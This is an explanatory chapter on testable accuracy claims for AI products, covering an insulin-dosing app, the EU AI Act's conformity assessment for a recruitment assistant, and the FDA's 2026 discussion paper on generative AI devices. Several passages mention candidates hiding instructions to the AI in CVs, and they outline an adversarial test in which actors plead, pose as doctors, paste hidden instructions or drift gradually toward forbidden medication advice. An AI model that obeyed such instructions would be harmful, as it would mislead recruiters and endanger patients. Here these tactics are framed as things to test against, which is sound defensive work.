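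Small error rates add up when a decision depends on several facts. Suppose the conversation software records each value wrongly 0.5% of the time, and each dose depends on seven readings and an answer about symptoms. If the errors are independent, the share of doses that depend on at least one wrong value is

1 − 0.995^8 ≈ 3.9%.

Recording a reading as 121 instead of 120 usually makes no difference to the dose, but missing a symptom could be serious. UpDoc's lock responds to symptoms the software has recorded, so it can't respond if a patient mentions feeling shaky and the software fails to record it.

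Some protections work even when the inputs are wrong. With UpDoc's default settings, a patient on 20 units can't go above 24 in one step, whatever the software has recorded. A developer can verify this limit in the code and claim it without conditions. The limit makes a wrong dose less dangerous but not less likely. Four maximum increases in a row would still double the dose, so the clinician's maximum also matters.

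The developer could also have the app repeat each value and ask the patient to confirm it. If patients caught four out of five mistakes, the error rate would fall to 0.1% per value, and about 0.8% of doses would be based on a wrong value. But this calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to catch every mistake. A patient with poor hearing and a noisy kitchen may be harder for the software to understand and also less likely to notice an error when the app repeats a value. Multiplying the error rates of separate parts can therefore make the whole product look much safer than it is.

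For this reason, the whole product needs its own test, from what the patient says to the instruction that the patient receives. The claim might read:

> In at most 1% of sessions, the patient receives an instruction that differs from the one the clinician's plan gives for the patient's actual readings and symptoms.

The wrapper makes this test much easier to score than a test of free text. The tester records the true values, perhaps from the glucose meter's memory, and runs the dosing code on them to get the correct instruction. A session fails if the patient received a different instruction, so no panel of experts has to judge the conversation. If 299 randomly chosen sessions produce no failures, the developer can make the claim with 95% confidence.

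The comparison must use the words the patient heard or read, because a language model that rephrases "22 units" could introduce an error after the code has finished. Inserting the number into a fixed sentence would remove that risk. The sample should include the accents, background noise and vague answers found in ordinary use. Dangerous symptoms will be too rare in such a sample, so testers also need actors to report them, and should present those results separately. They should also count unnecessary locks separately, because an app that always locked would never give a wrong dose.

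If the developer replaces the language model, the conditional claim about the dosing code remains valid because the code is the same, but the end-to-end claim lapses until someone repeats the test. Neither public description of UpDoc's change control plan lists replacing the model as an approved change. The company has to assess whether any change outside the plan requires a new submission to the FDA.

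## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, the EU's AI Act requires it to show that the system meets the Act's requirements and to tell customers how accurate it is. This makes a performance claim part of the product's legal paperwork. The Act calls this company the provider, and calls an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, the deployer. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the procedure and postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 at the earliest. No provider has to meet them yet, but the recruitment assistant's developer can already prepare.

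### Intended purpose and high-risk classification

The provider begins by writing down the intended purpose. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. So if the provider mentions only summaries in the assistant's instructions but promises in a sales presentation that it will "find your five best candidates", ranking is also part of the intended purpose, and the provider has to test it.

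An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU product laws, including those on medical devices. A system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an independent assessment of the system itself, or of a product that uses it as a safety component. Software that drafts X-ray reports would probably fall into this group. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement.

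Some Annex III systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's likely performance at work.

According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that ranks candidates, for example, is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Software that organises information from CVs in a searchable database is exempt. The page calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, so the reason for the exemption isn't entirely clear.

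None of the examples covers summaries. The version of the recruitment assistant that fills twelve fields with quotations resembles the exempt database, at least if recruiters still read the applications. A 150-word summary is harder to exempt because it selects the facts a recruiter sees before deciding whom to interview. The software that automatically invites qualified drivers clearly filters candidates. Restricting the output may therefore reduce the provider's legal duties as well as the amount of testing required.

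*Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that human involvement alone doesn't change a system's classification, so having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't settle it. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that a provider relying on the exemption must record its reasoning, including why the system doesn't perform profiling, and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment kept the registration requirement but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but a rejected candidate can't read even the summary. It is safer to assume that the free-text assistant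 is high-risk.

### What the provider has to test and write down

The Act comes closest to requiring a testable claim in its rules on risk management. *Article 9* requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its intended purpose. "At most 1% of summaries contain a material unsupported statement" fits this requirement well. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter asking the assistant to rank candidates, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

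Article 3 doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", so the provider could apply the threshold to the failure rate it measured or to the upper confidence limit on the true rate. If 3 summaries out of 300 failed, the measured rate would be 1%, but the 95% upper limit would be about 2.6%. A provider could therefore meet its own 1% threshold with evidence consistent with a failure rate more than twice as high. To avoid this, the provider should state the confidence level as part of the threshold.

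Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. The provider must identify the system's version, describe the testing procedures and data, and explain why its metrics suit the system. It must also describe any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, and include test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. These details make it harder to cheat, because the dates can show whether the provider set its threshold before testing, and a complete set of reports would include failed attempts. The July amendment allows small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, to use a simplified documentation form.

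The documentation must also state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. This can be difficult if the provider doesn't know which candidates belong to which group. The amendment lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

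Deployers don't normally see the technical documentation, but they receive the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the provider must add results for particular groups and specify the inputs the system can handle. The instructions must also describe how people should oversee the system, how long it should last and what maintenance it needs.

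The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The system must also resist attempts to manipulate it, such as inputs designed to cause mistakes. A candidate who hides instructions to the AI in a CV could be making such an attempt.

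"Accuracy" has a broader meaning here than the share of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Commission's request for European standards describes it as the system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed". Article 3 similarly defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. The broader meaning helps with free text, which has no simple share of correct answers, but it also means the provider can't declare only the most flattering metric. The recruitment assistant therefore needs limits on both omissions and invented facts.

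### Who checks the evidence

It is a common mistake to think that a public authority approves every high-risk AI system. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own product. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns the procedures as follows, although its online text doesn't yet include the July changes for Annex I products:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
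| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including recruitment and education | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if suitable standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| Products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

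The provider's own assessment is called internal control, and Annex VI of the Act describes it in three short steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. This system consists of the company's written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and correcting faults.
2. The provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the product complies.
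3. The provider verifies that the way it designed the product, and its plans for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking to state that its system complies with the Act. Many buyers take the marking for an official seal of approval, but for the recruitment assistant it would mean that the company had checked its own work and accepted legal responsibility for the result.

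An assessment by a notified body is more demanding. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body can run its own. This could matter for a free-text claim, because an outsider could draw new cases and score them without knowing what result the provider hoped for. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

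Notified bodies will need suitable expertise. The July amendment introduced a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI a body may assess, with a separate code for generative AI. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may temporarily also check AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements on notified bodies and identifies gaps in the rules.

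Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a notified body, if it applies harmonised standards. The July amendment keeps this option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, manufacturers of these products can't use the option.

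A further change affects companies that build products on their own foundation models. If such a company sold a recruitment assistant, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise the assistant, but the company would still do its own pre-sale assessment. The AI Office is responsible for pre-sale assessments only if the Act requires an outside assessment, and it must delegate them to notified bodies.

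Authorities mostly check self-assessed systems after sale. They can demand the documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The threat of a fine gives providers a reason to be honest, but it doesn't show buyers whether anyone outside the company has examined a particular claim. The Commission may later require notified bodies for other Annex III uses, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

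### The new dates

The high-risk requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027.

In the amendment's introduction, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities, and argues that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much. This is partly convincing, because a company that designs its testing before the standards exist may have to repeat the work later. But none of these reasons prevents a provider from setting a threshold and testing against it now.

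A system already on the market when the requirements take effect remains outside them until its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities will use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, what matters is when the provider first sold or supplied a unit of the same "type and model". This test suits machines better than software that changes every month. The Act doesn't define a significant change, so it is unclear whether a revised prompt would count. The rule also gives the assistant's provider an incentive to release version 2.3 before December 2027 and then keep its design unchanged, even if a better version is available.

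### What the standards add

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers, but only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Following a standard is voluntary, though a provider that doesn't use one must describe its own solution in the technical documentation.

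The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. One of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. It can help a provider organise its testing and record-keeping, but a provider can follow it and still sell an inaccurate system, so compliance doesn't support a claim about the system's failure rate.

A separate series, prEN 18229, covers accuracy ("pr" marks a draft). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected Part 2 to cover both accuracy and robustness. The drafters appear to have moved accuracy to a new Part 4 in August 2026, so older descriptions may give the wrong part number. The standard was meant to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. CEN and CENELEC are also working on technical reports about accuracy in particular tasks, including one on natural language.

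None of this work is likely to set an acceptance threshold because, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, European standards bodies usually avoid difficult value judgments and researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. International standards on software testing also mostly describe procedures rather than set thresholds. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, which could provide more detail, but it was uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

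If the final standards follow this approach, two providers could follow the same standard even if one limits faulty summaries to 1% and the other to 10%. A buyer who sees a reference to the standard would still have to look up the provider's limit.

### A product built on another company's model

The recruitment assistant's provider is responsible for the whole product, even though another company built the foundation model inside it. The provider needs information from that company to complete the documentation. Article 25 requires the two companies to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added fines for breaking this rule.

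Suppliers of most free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models aren't. This could be awkward in practice, because a provider can download a model with publicly available weights without contacting the company that released it, and that company may have little interest in negotiating thousands of agreements.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to, for example if it sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants. The chatbot's provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the chatbot's provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the employer would then have to gather the evidence without that help.

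A supplier's documents can help the provider decide what to test, but they can't replace a test of the finished assistant. The supplier's separate duties under the Act concern the general-purpose model, and meeting them doesn't show that the assistant writes accurate summaries.

### Changes after sale

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Adding a button that ranks candidates would alter the intended purpose. Replacing the foundation model could affect accuracy, so an unplanned replacement would probably count too.

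The definition gives providers a reason to plan ahead. The assistant's provider could include this rule in its first assessment:

> The provider may replace the foundation model with a newer version from the same supplier. Before release, the new version must pass the full accuracy test on a fresh sample, with the same thresholds and confidence level.

The legal effect of such a plan is clearest for systems that continue to learn after sale, because Article 43 expressly provides that changes determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. The assistant doesn't learn from use, so its provider would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition of substantial modification. Relying on them seems reasonable, but a cautious provider would get legal advice first.

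The FDA had to agree to UpDoc's change control plan for its insulin app before the company could use it, but under internal control, nobody outside the provider has to approve the plan for the recruitment assistant. The recruitment assistant's plan also saves less work, because the provider would carry out any new assessment itself. For a medical device, avoiding another assessment by a notified body could save much more time and money.

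A supplier may also change its model without telling the provider. The assistant still has to perform consistently throughout its life, so the provider should require advance notice of changes in the written contract and monitor the model for unannounced ones.

### Monitoring real use

The Act requires providers to collect and review experience from real use of their systems and to correct problems they find. Providers describe how they will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The July amendment dropped the planned compulsory template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to the recruitment assistant.

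A provider that relies only on complaints would miss most of the assistant's errors. Rejected candidates don't see their summaries, and a recruiter who trusts a summary has no reason to look for an invented job title. The plan should therefore include regular tests of randomly chosen summaries and specify what the provider will do if too many fail. These tests require access to the full applications, so the provider's contracts with employers must permit that access and comply with data protection law.

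Employers, as deployers, must also follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the assistant repeatedly left out the qualifications of candidates from one ethnic group, and employers rejected those candidates as a result, the provider might have to report an incident even if each summary looked harmless on its own.

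### An accuracy declaration for the recruitment assistant

The assistant's earlier claim covered unsupported statements. For the instructions for use, the provider has to add omissions, test results and known weaknesses. With invented figures, the declaration might read:

> Version 2.3 of the assistant summarises one candidate's qualifications and work history for a recruiter who also has the full application. Recruiters must not use it to score, rank or reject candidates. At most 1% of summaries contain a material statement unsupported by the application, and at most 3% omit a material fact. Each limit holds at 95% confidence. An attachment defines "material", "unsupported" and "omit". In March 2027 the provider tested one summary for each of 773 applications, drawn at random from those that client employers had received in the previous six months. Two trained recruiters compared each summary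 with the application, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2 summaries with material unsupported statements and 14 with material omissions. These limits apply to typed English-language applications for office jobs, up to ten pages long. In a separate sample of 473 candidates with foreign qualifications, one summary contained a material unsupported statement. Errors are more common in long CVs. The test did not cover applications containing hidden instructions to the AI. This declaration expires on 31 March 2028. It lapses earlier if the provider changes the model, prompt or settings, unless the change is on the attached list of planned changes and the new version has passed the same test.

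The results support both limits. With 2 failures in 773 summaries, the upper limit for unsupported statements is about 0.8%, and with 14 failures, the upper limit for omissions is about 2.8%. The declaration still doesn't satisfy every article on its own:

| Provision | What the declaration covers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, intended purpose | The task, the users and forbidden uses | Sales material that makes the same promise |
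| Article 9, testing | Two metrics, each with a threshold | Proof that the provider set the thresholds before testing |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, documentation | The version, the test method and the results | Signed reports, and reasons why the metrics are suitable |
| Article 13, instructions | Expected accuracy, one group's results, input limits and known weaknesses | Contact details, oversight measures, and levels of robustness and cybersecurity |
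| Article 15, accuracy | Declared levels and metrics | Evidence that the levels are appropriate, and tests against attacks |

The provider can fill most of these gaps with more paperwork. The missing evidence about hidden instructions is more serious, because candidates have an obvious motive to use them. Disclosing the gap doesn't make the assistant resistant to manipulation, so the provider should have testers attack it and report how much effort the testers made.

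The provider also needs to justify the different thresholds. It allows three times as many omissions as inventions, perhaps because a recruiter can find a missing fact in the application. If the provider's monitoring shows that most recruiters don't read the application, the 3% limit on omissions becomes much harder to defend.

### Whether "appropriate" can be enforced

The table does not show whether 1% and 3% are appropriate levels. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines, benchmarks or court decisions that would settle such a question. They warn that the accuracy requirement may be difficult to enforce and that providers may fall back on superficial tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity rules in the same article of the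 Act.

The Act's vague wording is partly deliberate. EU product laws normally state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards, so that the law doesn't become outdated as technology changes. A single accuracy figure would also make little sense across all high-risk uses. One material error in a hundred job summaries might be tolerable, but one dangerous insulin dose in a hundred would not be. The errors to count also differ between a summary, a diagnosis and a face match.

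However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the EU's own approach requires such laws to be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even without standards. According to *Recital 74*, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), accuracy should be appropriate to the intended purpose and in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art. An authority could therefore compare the assistant with rival products, or with recruiters who read applications without it. If several rivals achieved 0.1% on similar applications, the provider would have trouble defending 1%. But nobody can make that comparison if every provider defines a material error differently.

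A false declaration is much easier to challenge than a low standard. An authority that found seven material inventions in 299 random summaries could contradict the declared 1% limit without deciding what "appropriate" means. But a provider can protect itself by declaring an easily met limit of 10%, and the authority would then have to argue that 10% isn't good enough for recruitment.

The defence of flexible wording is therefore convincing on failure rates but weaker on how providers report them. Whether its product writes summaries or recognises faces, every provider could state how many cases it tested, how it chose them, how many failed and what confidence level it used. The Act requires some of this information in the technical documentation, but it doesn't clearly require all of it in the instructions given to buyers. Lawmakers could add that requirement without setting an error rate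 for any product.

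## Review by the US Food and Drug Administration

The recruitment assistant has no medical purpose, so its developer needs no approval from the FDA. US law treats AI as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Suppose another company sells a chat assistant to adults with high blood pressure. Patients type in readings from a home monitor, and the assistant explains what the readings mean and when to contact the clinic. The assistant is probably a medical device because the company offers it for managing a disease.

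The company needs evidence for the use it describes. If the intended use is explaining readings, the company has to show that the explanations are right and that patients understand them. If it adds "recommends changes in medication" to the description, it also has to show that those changes are safe, even if the software stays the same.

A medical device can reach the US market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, as the makers of FractureDetect and UpDoc did. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can file a De Novo request, and later products can use its device for comparison. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies.

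### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review generative AI devices. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether it has the legal powers to carry out the ideas. The paper doesn't change policy or set the evidence that future applications will need, but it shows companies what kind of evidence the FDA is considering.

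Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's 30-page discussion paper and its 26 questions in detail. Innolitics has campaigned for some of the paper's ideas, so its enthusiasm for them deserves some caution.

### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two scales. The first scale describes what the function does. In order of increasing risk, it can:

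1. give information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
2. give information that directs someone to act, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care
3. take action under a clinician's supervision
4. take action with no supervision.

The second scale rates the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. Advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high, even though it also only provides information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision.

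*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices. Supervision lowers the probability of harm because a person may catch the mistake. Suppose a system proposes a wrong prescription in 1% of cases, and the doctor who signs the prescriptions catches 80% of the wrong ones. Then 0.2% of patients get a wrong prescription. Without the doctor, the system would need a failure rate of 0.2% to do equally well. A company that relies on the doctor should measure what share of errors the doctor catches, since people who trust a system may stop checking it.

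The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't move it down the grid. A function for patients may move up because patients can't easily check the answer. Reviewers would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

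Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from a law firm, points out that the grid doesn't help a company work out whether its product is a device. The grid also doesn't specify how much evidence each of its parts requires, or how it fits the three existing risk classes for devices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made a related complaint in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar products differently. It also fears that sharp jumps in requirements would tempt companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. The blood pressure assistant shows how easily either problem could arise. "Your reading is above your target" is information,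 "Call your clinic today" directs the patient to act, and "Readings like this usually need a call to the clinic" could be either.

### Assessing competence

The FDA argues that a device with open-ended inputs, like a doctor, can't be tested on every possible case, and proposes to assess it in a similar way. Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors on a range of abilities, new doctors practise under supervision, and many are reassessed later. For a device, a company would first run large numbers of tests without patients, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results in more realistic clinical settings.

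The FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking, from which a company would choose according to the product's intended use and risk:

| Group | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Time taken to escalate; too many or too few referrals to urgent care |
| Safety | Keeping within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, gradual drift; unnecessary refusals |
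| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and doing the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on one explanation too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
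| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, users' overreliance on the device |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic ability | Planning steps and using tools | Noticing a tool's errors; asking a person before irreversible actions |

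These ten elements are subjects to test. To turn them into performance claims, a company has to define a failure and set a threshold for each element it uses. An average score across all ten would be a poor substitute, because it could hide a serious weakness in one.

Lenz notices a similar gap. Device makers normally derive their acceptance criteria from a written description of what the product must do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for software whose outputs vary. She says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing.

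The company would test the final product, configured as patients will use it, and could not rely on tests of the foundation model alone. A high score for the model on a medical exam would therefore not show that the blood pressure assistant gives good explanations. According to Innolitics, the FDA is also considering shared benchmarks that would let reviewers compare products. But the agency recognises that the questions in public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data, that scores may have risen too high to separate good products from bad, and that the cases may not resemble those of real patients.

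### Who marks the answers

The FDA suggests that companies set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing, and use rubrics that follow clinical guidelines or that experts have validated. Human graders should be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer, and the FDA would expect the same of an automated judge.

Using a judge from a third company removes one conflict of interest, but the judge can still make the same mistakes as the product, so clinicians should check a sample of its judgments. According to the FDA's record of an advisory committee meeting, Aldo Badano warned that models can overfit to standard test sets, that expert evaluation is expensive and subjective, and that automated evaluation needs careful oversight.

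Many questions from patients have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the product with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The choice could decide whether a product passes. The panel's consensus is probably the harder standard, because its members have time to discuss a case and correct each other's mistakes.

Comparing a product with clinicians also takes more testing than comparing it with a fixed limit. Suppose the assistant and a typical clinician both give unsafe advice in 2% of cases. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the assistant is less than one percentage point worse, the company would need about 2,400 answers from each, or 4,800 in all. If the FDA accepted a fixed limit of 3% instead, about 1,600 answers from the assistant would be enough.

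### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarking may not show how a product will perform in care. It lists five ways to find out, roughly in order of rigour:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the product answers past inputs from real patients, with artificial cases added where real ones are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, it runs in a working clinic, but its outputs are hidden from the people giving care.
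3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians review the product's work on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients as they use the product, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Whether a product needs a prospective study should depend on what the company claims, because the earlier methods can't test every claim. Old messages are of limited use for testing a conversation, since the patient's next message would have depended on the assistant's reply. A shadow deployment has the same weakness for a chat product. The patient never sees the assistant's answer, so the test can't show whether they would have misunderstood it.

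Actors can hold a whole conversation and can report chest pain far more often than real patients do. But they know they are acting and may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would. If the maker of the blood pressure assistant claimed that users' blood pressure fell, only a prospective study with a suitable comparison group would provide direct evidence.

### A claim about keeping within scope

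Keeping within scope is a good element to turn into a performance claim, because the failures are fairly easy to define. The assistant's maker could write:

> Version 1.4 of the assistant explains home blood pressure readings to adults with diagnosed high blood pressure. In ordinary use, it gives a new diagnosis or advice to start, stop or change a medicine in at most 1% of conversations, and it refuses a request within its task in at most 5%. When actors press it for forbidden advice using the published tactics, it gives such advice in at most 5% of conversations. Each limit holds at 95% confidence.

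The claim uses the whole conversation as its unit because small risks add up over many replies, and testing single questions would miss the gradual drift that concerns the FDA.

The company would also have to publish some definitions. Under these definitions, advice to halve a dose would fail even if the assistant added "but ask your doctor first". Telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance would always count as within the task, because otherwise a safety rule could stop the assistant from responding to an emergency.

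To test the two limits on ordinary use, the company could recruit 473 patients at random from the clinics it plans to serve and have each hold one conversation with the assistant about their own readings. Two clinicians independent of both companies would read each conversation, and a third would settle disagreements. The assistant would pass if at most one conversation contained forbidden advice and at most 15 contained a wrongful refusal. If the true rates were 0.1% for forbidden advice and 2% for wrongful refusals, and the two kinds of failure were independent, it would pass about 89% of the time.

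The third limit needs a separate test. Actors hold 181 conversations, each up to 20 messages long and based on a different patient's case. They plead, pretend to be doctors, paste in hidden instructions or move gradually from asking about readings to asking about medicines. The product passes if it gives forbidden advice in at most four conversations. The company should use many actors so that the conversations are close to independent. This limit covers only the published tactics.

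### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring once a product is on sale, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A company might rerun its benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance. The FDA asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring.

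Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version in one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. That is true, but patients can be exposed to those failures before monitoring catches them. Suppose the assistant gives forbidden advice in 3% of conversations. If the company tested 299 conversations and allowed no failures, it would almost certainly discover the problem before release. If it tested only 59, the assistant would have about a 17% chance of passing. Clinicians who then reviewed 100 random conversations a week would have about a 95% chance of seeing a failure in the first week. But if patients held 5,000 conversations that week, about 150 would have contained forbidden advice.

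That might be acceptable if the harm is minor and the company can withdraw the product quickly. The exchange works badly for rare, severe failures. If one conversation in 100,000 led to a dangerous mistake, clinicians reviewing 100 a week would wait about 19 years on average to see one. For those failures, the company needs other protection, such as fixed limits in ordinary code.

Lenz cites earlier FDA guidance saying that data collected after sale might sometimes fill gaps in the evidence of effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. In an earlier consultation, the device industry trade group AdvaMed opposed duplicative or prescriptive new monitoring requirements, as MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association, by contrast, argued that gaps remain in the monitoring of AI devices, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

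### Changes to the product and its foundation model

A change control plan lets a company make certain changes to a product after sale without a new review. The company describes the changes in advance, specifies the tests that each must pass and assesses the risks. The FDA agrees to the plan when it authorises the product. According to Covington, the FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them.

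These plans suit changes a company can foresee, such as a new language or a revised prompt. The FDA suggests that a company could benchmark a changed product on the same abilities as the original, and asks which changes the company could manage through its own quality system. The company should draw new cases for each test. But a plan doesn't help if performance declines without any change to the software, perhaps because patients have started asking different questions. Lenz notes that current rules require companies to verify a released product again when its design changes, so the rules may not cover this kind of decline.

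The foundation model's developer may also change the model without asking the device maker. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. The blood pressure assistant's maker could require advance notice of changes and keep using one fixed version until its replacement has passed the full test. This works only while the developer keeps the old version running, so the contract should specify how long it will do so. According to the FDA's record of a meeting of its advisory committee, a speaker, Dr Dreyer, recommended tracking the device's performance and separately validating changes to the foundation model.

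Device makers may also know too little about the model they are using. The FDA's advisers wanted applications to include error rates, hallucination rates, the severity of errors and the repeatability of results. According to the FDA's summary of the discussion, the advisers recognised that companies using someone else's foundation model may find this information difficult to provide.

The FDA proposes a voluntary master file as a remedy. The foundation model's developer would send the agency confidential information in the file, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. It might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients and any promise to announce updates. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative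 AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a maker of gel capsules showing the FDA a secret recipe without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsules.

One file could serve many applications, which would save work. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to test its own product. One weakness, which the capsule comparison also shows, is that the device maker and the hospital might never see the information the FDA relies on. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose anything. A large device maker might be able to insist on a file when it negotiates a contract, but a small one probably couldn't.

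### Support and objections

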